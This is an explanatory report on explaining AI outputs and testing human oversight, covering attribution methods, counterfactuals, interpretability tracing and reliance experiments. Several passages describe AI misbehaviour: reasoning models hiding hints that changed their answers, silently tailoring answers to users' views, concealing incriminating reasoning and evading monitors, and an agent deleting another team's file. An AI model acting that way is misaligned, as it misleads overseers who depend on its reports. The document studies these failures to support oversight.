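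A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Seeing their results after the first three tasks may have had a more lasting effect, since the success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice could also explain the rise.

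All the participants knew they were in a study, and defects were far more frequent than they would be with a good agent. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on how people oversee AI in real work is only beginning, and most existing experiments use artificial checking tasks. A developer who must maintain the code for years has more reason to read it than a participant does, but may also have accepted hundreds of good results from the agent and be less inclined to read it.

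An agent could instead call the user back when it reaches an important choice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes Anthropic's approach as relying partly on this. But the agent must recognise that the choice matters. In the aquarium task, prices depended on whether the family lived in Washington State, and Magentic-UI assumed that it did not. One participant learned of this because the agent raised it, another happened to be watching at the right moment, and the other ten never noticed.

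## Knowing why the system gave a particular output

The drone's log shows that it gave the milk tanker a score of 0.9 for "military" and raised a flag, but not why. An engineer could explain how the network generally turns pictures into scores without knowing what in this picture made the score so high. The reviewer might discover that the mud on the markings was responsible, even if they don't know how many layers the network has. They need a local method of explanation, which Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defines as one that covers only a limited range of inputs around one case. A global method covers every kind of input a system can receive.

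The cause of an output is also different from a justification for it. Suppose the drone flags a real fuel truck, and an officer defends the flag by pointing out that the truck was supplying enemy tanks. That is a good reason to want the truck flagged, but the drone's camera recorded nothing about where the fuel was going. The network may have responded to the muddy track under the wheels, in which case it will also flag a tractor on a similar track.

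People affected by a decision are often owed a justification that also states what actually caused it. In Fleisher's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low. If something else caused the refusal, the bank has not given the explanation it owes, even if a low income is a good reason to refuse a loan.

### Why this and not that

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another. It finds that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. Miller calls what happened the *fact* and the expected alternative the *foil*. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving it closed, but not if the foil is turning on the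 air conditioning, since being hot would explain that too.

A reviewer who asks why the drone flagged the tanker might have any of these contrasts in mind:

- Why did the drone label the tanker military rather than civilian?
- Why did it flag this tanker but not the one parked behind it?
- Why did it flag the tanker today but not yesterday?

The tanker's long cylindrical tank may be part of the answer to the first question. It can't be the answer to the second, because the other tanker has the same kind of tank, or to the third, because this tanker had the same tank yesterday. Mud on this tanker could be the answer to all three if the other tanker was clean and this one had driven across a wet field overnight.

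A contrast also makes the answer shorter. To explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. A full explanation would cover every cause, including the eyes and wings, and Miller concludes from the research that complete explanations are too great a burden for people. But the short answer depends on knowing the foil, and people often just ask "why?". For the drone's operator, "rather than civilian" is a reasonable default because the software has only two labels. The software has no such default for the reviewer, who is thinking about the other tanker.

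### Dividing the score among features

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a share of the credit for an output. One common method comes from game theory. In the 1950s, Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed different amounts. In the drone example, the players are features of the picture and the winnings are the score for "military".

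Suppose the drone also carries a thermal camera, and its score depends on only two features, the heat a vehicle gives off and its shape. An engineer hides one or both and finds that the tanker scores 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with heat alone, 0.3 with shape alone and 0.9 with both. The amount heat adds to the score depends on whether shape is already included, so Shapley's method averages that amount over the two orders in which the features can be added.

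| Order | Heat adds | Shape adds |
|---|---|---|
| Heat first, then shape | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Shape first, then heat | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Heat therefore earns 0.5 and shape 0.3. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.8 from the starting score of 0.1. For any number of features *n*, the share of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

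Here *S* is a set of features that does not include *i*, |S| is the number of features in it, and *v*(S) is the score when only those features are present. The sum runs over all such sets. The first bracket is the proportion of possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, and the second is the change in score when *i* is added to *S*. With two features, each of the two sets has a weight of ½, as in the table.

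These shares don't show how the features work together. Heat alone adds 0.4 and shape alone adds 0.2, which would bring the score to only 0.7. The other 0.2 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally between them. A second drone might score the tanker 0.6 for heat alone and 0.4 for shape alone, with the same 0.1 for neither and 0.9 for both. Its features do not interact, but heat still gets a share of 0.5 and shape 0.3. If both drones raise a flag at any score above 0.55, a tarpaulin that hid the tanker's shape would stop the first drone from flagging it but not the second. A reviewer who saw only the shares could not predict this difference, because the shares are the same for both drones.

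The shares also depend on what "hiding" a feature means. A truck's shape can't simply be removed from a picture, so the engineer has to replace it with something, such as a grey patch or an average of many pictures, and each choice may give different shares. The number of combinations also doubles with each added feature. With 20 features there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

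LIME, which Fleisher uses as the main example, instead builds a simple stand-in for the network. For the tanker, it would work as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture, each with different patches greyed out.
2. Run every copy through the drone's network and record the result.
3. Fit a simple formula that predicts the results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each visible patch, with the most weight on copies that closely resemble the original.
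4. Show the patches with the largest amounts and grey out the rest.

This can expose a shortcut like the one in the story about the tank photographs. Fleisher describes a case in which LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The method is less helpful when several possible causes are in the same place. If LIME highlights the side of the tanker, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the network responded to the mud, the missing lettering or the curve of the tank.

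### The smallest change that would alter the output

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, usually the smallest one, that would have led to a different output. If *x* is the picture of the tanker and *f* gives the drone's label, the explanation is the picture *x′* closest to *x* for which *f*(*x′*) is "civilian". "Civilian" is the foil, and the counterfactual is the change in the causes that would have produced it.

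With the hand-written rule about seven metres and bright markings, anyone can work out what would have changed the output. A nine-metre tanker covered in mud would not have been flagged if it had been at least two metres shorter or if its markings had been clean. Neither change counts as the smaller one under the rule, because there is no natural way to compare length with dirt. But the second answer is the useful one, because the driver can wash the tanker but cannot shorten it.

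With a network, software has to search for a change that would flip the label. The smallest change to the picture's pixel values may be some faint dots that no one would notice, and the reviewer could learn nothing about tankers from them. Engineers can avoid this by limiting the search to changes that mean something to people, such as cleaner markings or a higher sun.

People can test a counterfactual on the system itself rather than on a stand-in. The reviewer can have the tanker washed, send the drone over the same road in the same light, and see whether it raises a flag. If it doesn't, the reviewer has good evidence that the mud mattered but still doesn't know how the network processed it.

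However, testing one change at a time can mislead when more than one cause would have been enough to produce the output. Suppose the first drone flagged everything that scored above 0.2. Hiding the tanker's shape would leave the score at 0.5, and hiding its heat would leave it at 0.3. Neither change would prevent the flag, so a reviewer might wrongly conclude that neither feature contributed to it.

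### What a system writes about its own reasons

A language model can explain its output in ordinary sentences. *Reasoning models* write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and users can also ask a model to explain its answer afterwards. Either explanation is easier to read than a list of shares, but it may sound right without being true. *Faithfulness* means that an explanation reports what actually produced the output.

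Nobody can directly check whether a model's written reasoning gives the real cause of an output without already knowing that cause. Researchers therefore introduce a cause themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint was probably responsible, and the researchers can check whether the written reasoning cites it as a reason.

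Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this test with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. One hint said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was, for example, D. In another, a black square marked the right answer in a series of easy examples and then appeared beside one option in the real question. A second language model judged whether the reasoning indicated that the hint had changed the answer. Repeating the hint was not enough. The table gives the share of switched answers that met this standard.

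| Hint | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

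The reasoning models did much better than the others, but even they failed to mention the professor in about a third to a half of cases. Some omissions may be accurate, because something other than the hint may have changed the answer. Models changed between 1% and 5% of their answers for unrelated reasons, such as small differences in wording, while the hints typically changed 10% to 30%. These unrelated changes are too few to explain the bottom rows of the table.

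Chua and Evans suspect that the difference between the two groups comes from training. DeepSeek-R1's developers mainly rewarded correct final answers, whatever the reasoning looked like. Developers of older models also rewarded text that people would rate highly, and people may prefer a confident argument to an admission that the model deferred to a professor. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, it gave higher scores to those that concealed the hint. This evidence is indirect because they had no access to the scoring programs the developers used.

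Newer models vary widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models with published weights on 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Young also reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

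In the same experiment, a keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress mention of it in what they tell the user. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that final answers are shorter and omit many other things. Either way, an operator who sees only the answer will miss much of what a reviewer can find in the full text.

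The hints in these experiments were mostly in the user's message. An AI agent also takes in emails, web pages and files through its tools, and it seems to be less open about those in its reasoning. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 models with published weights about contested issues, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also included signs of what the user would like to hear, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some signs were plain summaries of the user's views, while others, such as browsing history, required the model to infer those views.

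The researchers counted how often an answer followed the user's preference but its reasoning included no statement that the model had decided to tailor it. If *F* is the share of answers that follow the preference and *R* is the share of those whose reasoning includes that statement, the silent share is *F* × (1 − *R*). For example, if half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those include the statement, then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers are silently tailored.

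Every model's silent share was higher when the preference came through a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Eleven of the models took a separate test in which they had to identify the preference, and each was right more than 80% of the time, so they weren't simply failing to understand the raw material.

Instructing the models to say where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often tailored their answers to the user's own messages without saying so. Gema and colleagues wrote the tool calls in advance rather than letting the models choose them, so the size of the gap might differ for an agent at work. A second judge from another company gave different rates but the same overall pattern.

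All these tests check whether the reasoning leaves out one known influence. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) instead measures whether the steps in the reasoning are needed. In most of the general-purpose models it examined, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary for the answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, the figure was between 74% and 88% on five of six tasks. But an unnecessary step can still be true. Someone who sees at once that a film review is negative could write three accurate sentences about why, and crossing one out would not change the verdict.

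*Monitoring Monitorability* argues that people do not need strict faithfulness for most practical purposes, as long as they can identify the behaviour they care about. A reviewer who wants to know why an agent deleted another team's file may need only the line where the agent noted that the file was in use. Even this lower standard may be getting harder to meet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. It also reports that the model could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to, although it broke safety and security rules less often overall.

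### Tracing the steps inside the network

Engineers can bypass the written account and examine the network's own activity. The main difficulty is that a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active units means little. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, dealt with this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in several steps:

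1. They trained a more readable replacement for part of the model. It has 30 million *features*, which in this context are patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it".
2. For one prompt, they recorded which features were active and how strongly each affected the others and the answer.
3. They removed the connections that made little difference and grouped features with similar meanings. What remains is a *circuit*, a diagram of the main steps from prompt to answer.
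4. They suppressed or swapped groups of features in the original model to see whether its answer changed as the diagram predicted.

When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not easily explain this answer on its own, although the diagram also showed a more direct path operating alongside the two steps.

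The same method showed that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers was false. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the total at about 92, and the other worked out the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it generated a description of the school procedure of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

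That reply justifies the answer, since anyone who follows those steps will get 95, but it does not correctly describe what caused the model to give it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them by a different process. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found another unfamiliar method in three mid-sized models, which represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by a process like turning the hands of a clock. On a ten-hour dial, for example, moving nine hours forward from 6 leads to 5.

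Tracing can also explain why a model gave one output rather than another. In another of Anthropic's examples, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her abdomen, and the model suggested asking whether her vision was disturbed. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about her appetite instead, a question that would fit a gallbladder problem. So the preeclampsia features explain why the model suggested asking about her vision rather than her appetite.

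Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from these successes. Even those examples capture a small fraction of what happened in the model. A reviewer who tried this method on the milk tanker case would probably not get a satisfying explanation.

Researchers have begun to compare models' internal activity directly with their written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested whether the models that acknowledged a hint from an authority were also those it affected most internally. Across 30 reasoning texts, the correlation was near zero (0.006), but the hint had changed the answer in only nine of them, too few to settle the question.

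### Whether a stand-in can explain the original

LIME explains the drone's network using a separate formula, and Anthropic explains Claude 3.5 Haiku using a replacement that is not quite the same model. Some critics think explanations based on such stand-ins are rationalisations. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call them "fool's gold" because the reasons they give may have no causal connection with the original system's output. People then falsely believe they understand the system.

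Fleisher restates the objection as an argument with three premises: the stand-in computes something different from the original network, it sometimes gives a different output, and a stand-in with both faults probably provides no significant understanding of the network. Fleisher accepts the first two, since a readable stand-in that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary. He rejects the third because scientists learn a great deal from models with the same faults.

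The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another, which isn't true of any real gas. Yet learning it helps people understand why a sealed can may burst in a fire. Biologists likewise use a model of an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats share food.

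Falsehoods like these make a model simple enough to grasp, show which factors matter little, and isolate one pattern from many others. Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods do the same. When LIME greys out the road and the sky around the tanker, it falsely represents their influence as zero, but it correctly shows the reviewer that they made little difference.

This is a good reply to the claim that stand-ins can never provide understanding, but it does not show that any particular stand-in does. Physicists know the conditions in which the gas law breaks down, but a reviewer may not know where a stand-in for the drone's network fails. Suppose the stand-in agrees with the network on 95 of 100 altered pictures, and the other five are the only ones with clean markings. It would be right about most of the pictures but wrong about what the reviewer wants to know.

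Fleisher agrees that stand-ins must be justified in the same way as other scientific models, partly by making accurate predictions, and concedes that many may not yet deserve trust. LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley's formula, can rank different features as most important for the same output. Unlike the biologist, who cannot rerun the evolution of bats, the reviewer can run the network on as many new pictures as they want, including plenty with clean markings. Lindsey's team likewise checked against the original model when it swapped Texas for California, so that result is more convincing than the diagram alone.

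### What an operator has time for

An operator who must decide about a flag before the vehicle enters a tunnel has perhaps five seconds. In that time a person can take in a highlighted patch or a short contrast, such as "military rather than civilian: no markings visible". The contrast is probably more useful, because it suggests what would have changed the output, and the operator can look for markings by sending the drone round to the other side. It would take experiments to find out whether such displays improve people's decisions.

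The software also has to produce the explanation in time. If the network takes a hundredth of a second to process a picture, LIME would take five seconds to test 500 altered copies, and by then the vehicle would be in the tunnel. Calculating exact Shapley shares for 20 features would take almost three hours. The drone's designers would have to use a faster approximation, and someone should compare it with the exact calculation before operators rely on it.

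When a system writes out its reasoning, an operator can read a sentence or two of the final answer, while a reviewer can spend an afternoon on the whole chain of thought, looking for influences that the answer omits and comparing the text with the log of what the system did. The reviewer also has time to wash the tanker and repeat the flight, or to check a stand-in against hundreds of new pictures.

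Only a reviewer could use internal tracing, and most reviewers would need a specialist to do it. Lindsey's team warns that even its interface for exploring the diagrams takes time to master. The manufacturer would also have to give the specialist access to the network's weights, and it may refuse.

The commander cannot wait for an explanation of every flag, but can learn from many explanations between missions. If the highlighted patches on false flags are often on muddy panels, the commander could ask the reviewer to test the drone on clean and dirty trucks on the same road, and avoid relying on it after heavy rain in the meantime.

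## Testing whether people understand, and whether it helps them decide

If the commander asks whether the highlighted patches have made the drone easier to understand, the operator may well sincerely say yes. That answer is a self-report, which measures how well someone feels they understand a system, whereas a test measures what they can do with their knowledge. The two measures can differ a lot, even for household objects.

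### Asking people whether they understand

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated their understanding of every item. They then explained in writing, step by step, how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, they gave lower scores.

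Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. One explanation is that people recognise the general kind of mechanism and mistake this for knowing the details. The operator knows that the drone's software compares shapes and markings, and could easily feel that this explains how it tells a fuel truck from a milk tanker.

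Education does not necessarily make people better at judging their own understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but did not do so for everyday devices, so an engineer's confidence also needs testing. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that people also become less confident that they understand something after trying to explain something unrelated. A commander who asked an operator how a zipper works might make the operator more modest about the drone, but would not learn what the operator knows about it.

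Studies of AI explanations still often use self-reports. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested explanations that answer "why this and not that?" for programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Some received a full explanation of each action, some a shorter contrastive one and some none. Winikoff analysed 104 responses.

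People given contrastive explanations trusted the systems about half a point more, on a five-point scale, than people given full ones, but felt they understood better in only one of the six scenarios. Neither kind clearly raised trust compared with giving no explanation. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given none.

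A contrastive explanation can also answer the wrong question. In one scenario, it explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip, and participants preferred the full explanation.

Nobody in the experiment had to find a mistake or predict what the drone would do. Winikoff treats both systems as trustworthy, so more trust was a good result. But a plausible explanation of a faulty drone might have raised people's ratings just as much.

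### Predicting what the system will do

Predicting is one of the six abilities that Speith and colleagues describe. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested it in two ways in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In *forward simulation*, a person sees a new input and predicts the system's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, the system's output and an altered version of the input, and predicts the output for the altered version. For example, the operator might see the muddy tanker that the drone flagged, then the same picture with clean lettering, and predict whether the drone would still flag it.

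The forward test had four stages:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the system's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

Hase and Bansal made sure the system was wrong on half the inputs. Otherwise people could predict its outputs well by solving the task themselves. In the valley where the drone labels 97.9% of vehicles correctly, an operator who is good at recognising trucks could predict 97.9% of its labels without knowing anything about the drone. If the drone were wrong about half the test pictures, this method would score only 50%.

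The experiment used two neural networks, one that judged whether film reviews were positive and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. LIME, which fits a simple formula around one case, raised prediction accuracy for the income network by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. A method that showed a similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by about 10 points, from 63%. No other method clearly helped, but most estimates were uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the tests could have missed moderate benefits. Some of the improvement in the forward test may also have come from seeing the 16 examples twice.

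Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but these ratings did not predict their accuracy. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. An explanation that combined several methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve participants' predictions.

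Someone who has only memorised examples, like the operator who learned the manufacturer's table, can still do well on a prediction test. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, therefore uses test questions that differ systematically from the examples provided.

### Spotting errors and deciding when to intervene

An operator might correctly predict that the drone will flag a muddy truck with a cylindrical tank, but not know whether the truck carries milk or fuel. Testers therefore need to check separately whether the operator can spot errors. They can show the operator a mix of correct and incorrect flags and record how many of each the operator rejects. Both numbers matter because an operator who rejects every flag will catch every error but also reject every correct flag.

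*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways for a person to make an AI system safer. The person can take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detect its errors and decide whether to override them, or intervene on errors while relying on the system elsewhere, so that the two together do better than either alone. The paper adds that intervening requires control as well as understanding. For example, an operator who knows that a flag is wrong cannot prevent the mistake without a way to stop the patrol.

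An operator who has control still has to choose between several actions. Sending the drone back for a second look might take four minutes, long enough for a real fuel truck to disappear. A quiz only on whether each flag is right would not test whether the operator knows when a second look is worth the delay. A simulated mission could test this if the tester scored the outcome as well as the answers.

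### Appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose 80% of the drone's flags are right, and the operator follows 90% of the right flags and 60% of the wrong ones. Because there are only two labels, overruling a wrong flag corrects it, and overruling a right flag creates an error. The manufacturer then adds explanations, and the operator now follows 98% of the right flags and 90% of the wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 flags.

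| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags followed (of 800) | 720 | 784 |
| Wrong flags overruled (of 200) | 80 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 800 (80%) | 804 (80.4%) |
| All flags followed | 840 | 964 |

Without explanations, the operator and the drone together score 80%, the same as the drone alone. With explanations, the operator follows 124 more flags, which might appear in a survey as a large gain in trust, but makes only four more correct decisions. The operator now acts on 180 wrong flags, up from 120. If acting on a wrong flag could mean attacking a milk tanker, the explanations have made the drone more dangerous, even though accuracy has risen slightly.

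More generally, let *a* be the share of the system's answers that are right, *R* the share of right answers the person follows and *W* the share of wrong ones. When overruling reverses the result:

accuracy of the pair = *aR* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *W*)

The pair does better than the system alone only if the person corrects more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. That condition is:

(1 − *W*) / (1 − *R*) > *a* / (1 − *a*)

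For a system that is right 80% of the time, the right-hand side is 4, so the operator must be more than four times as likely to overrule a wrong flag as a right one. Without explanations, the operator overrules 40% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones, which makes the pair no better than the drone alone. If the drone improved to 95%, the ratio would have to exceed 19, so an operator who was once useful could start to make the results worse. With the original drone, an explanation that left *R* at 90% and cut *W* to 20% would raise the pair's accuracy from 80% to 88%.

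*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. It can lead an operator to act on a wrong flag, or to overlook a truck because the drone did not flag it. Following many wrong flags doesn't prove automation bias, since someone studying the same blurred picture without the drone's flags might make the same mistakes. To measure the bias, researchers need a comparison group that decides without the machine's output.

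People can also rely on a system too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found this more common than relying on it too much. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. An operator may therefore need to judge their own abilities more accurately, as well as the drone's.

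### A model that people could predict but not correct

Being able to predict a system does not necessarily help people catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw its formula, while others saw only its predictions.

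The versions made the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour there came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature model's formula were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

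The researchers also included two apartments with strange layouts. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was much too high. People who could see the formula had the information to notice this, but they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see the formula.

That apartment was invented, so it had no true price, but the other, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real. People who saw the formula made larger errors when estimating its price than people who did not. A comparison group with no model made smaller errors than either group, which suggests that the model's prediction had raised people's estimates.

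A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave similar results. Later experiments suggested that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. When participants estimated every price before they saw the model, those who then saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than those who had seen it in the earlier experiments. The disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared when the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual layout.

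A list on the drone's screen of how much each feature contributed to a flag might also draw the operator's attention away from the dairy's name on the side of the tank. The researchers in the experiment could provide their note because they already knew which apartments were unusual, so a similar note would be harder to provide for the drone.

### Explanations and team accuracy

Many earlier studies had found that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a study, anything that persuades people to follow the AI will improve their accuracy, even a bad explanation, and letting the AI decide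 alone would be more accurate still.

For their own experiment, they recruited 1,626 people and chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, better than either alone. When the words behind the AI's answer were also highlighted, people scored 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

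On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer helped people when the AI was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations written by a person instead of software did not solve this problem. The researchers also tried showing evidence for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less often in those cases, but they were no more accurate overall, perhaps because they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

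Participants still liked some of these explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who received the human-written adaptive explanations said the AI had helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Language models can now write much more fluent explanations, but *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found in an experiment that explanations changed how often people followed the AI but not how accurate their decisions were.

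*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference.

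This last result does not rule out a benefit from explanations. The experiments with explanations differed from the others in many ways, including the tasks and the participants, which could have hidden an effect. Bansal's experiment is better evidence because it randomly assigned people to see explanations or not.

The meta-analysis gives stronger evidence about who can oversee a system well. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance (*g* = −0.54). In a set of experiments with the same design, the AI was right 73% of the time. People classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself.

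Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, the drone's operator needs to know about trucks, not only about the drone. The finding also means that an overseer who improved an older system's results may worsen those of its replacement, because AI has improved greatly since June 2023 and probably now outperforms people on many more of these tasks.

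### When explanations do help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which explanations helped a lot on one task and did not help on another. In the first experiment, 27 people had to work out the missing panel of a visual pattern. They chose the right panel 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

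In another experiment, 80 people answered LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them, and gave each of four groups a different kind of help.

| Help provided | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
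| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped people follow its right answers and correct its wrong ones, and the group that saw them was the only one to do better than the AI alone. Each question had several options, so people who rejected a wrong answer still had to find the right one. This group still corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes, and the size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

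One possible reason for the difference between the two tasks is that explanations were easier to check on the LSAT questions than on the visual puzzles. An LSAT question contains the whole argument in words, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text, and a bad argument for a wrong answer may reveal the mistake. The visual puzzles were also very hard for people, and explanations are probably less useful to people who could not do the task themselves. In a related experiment, participants solved 24.6% of the puzzles without AI, while people in Bansal's pilot study answered 67% of their LSAT questions correctly without help.

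Explanations can also improve accuracy without making errors easier to see. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications, and some saw written explanations.

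Participants overruled the AI too often. They rejected right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Even if every rejection of wrong advice had led to the correct judgment, their accuracy would have been about 64%, lower than if they had always followed the AI. Anything that made them follow it more could therefore help. The explanations improved accuracy by making people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right. The same explanations could harm people who already trust the AI too much.

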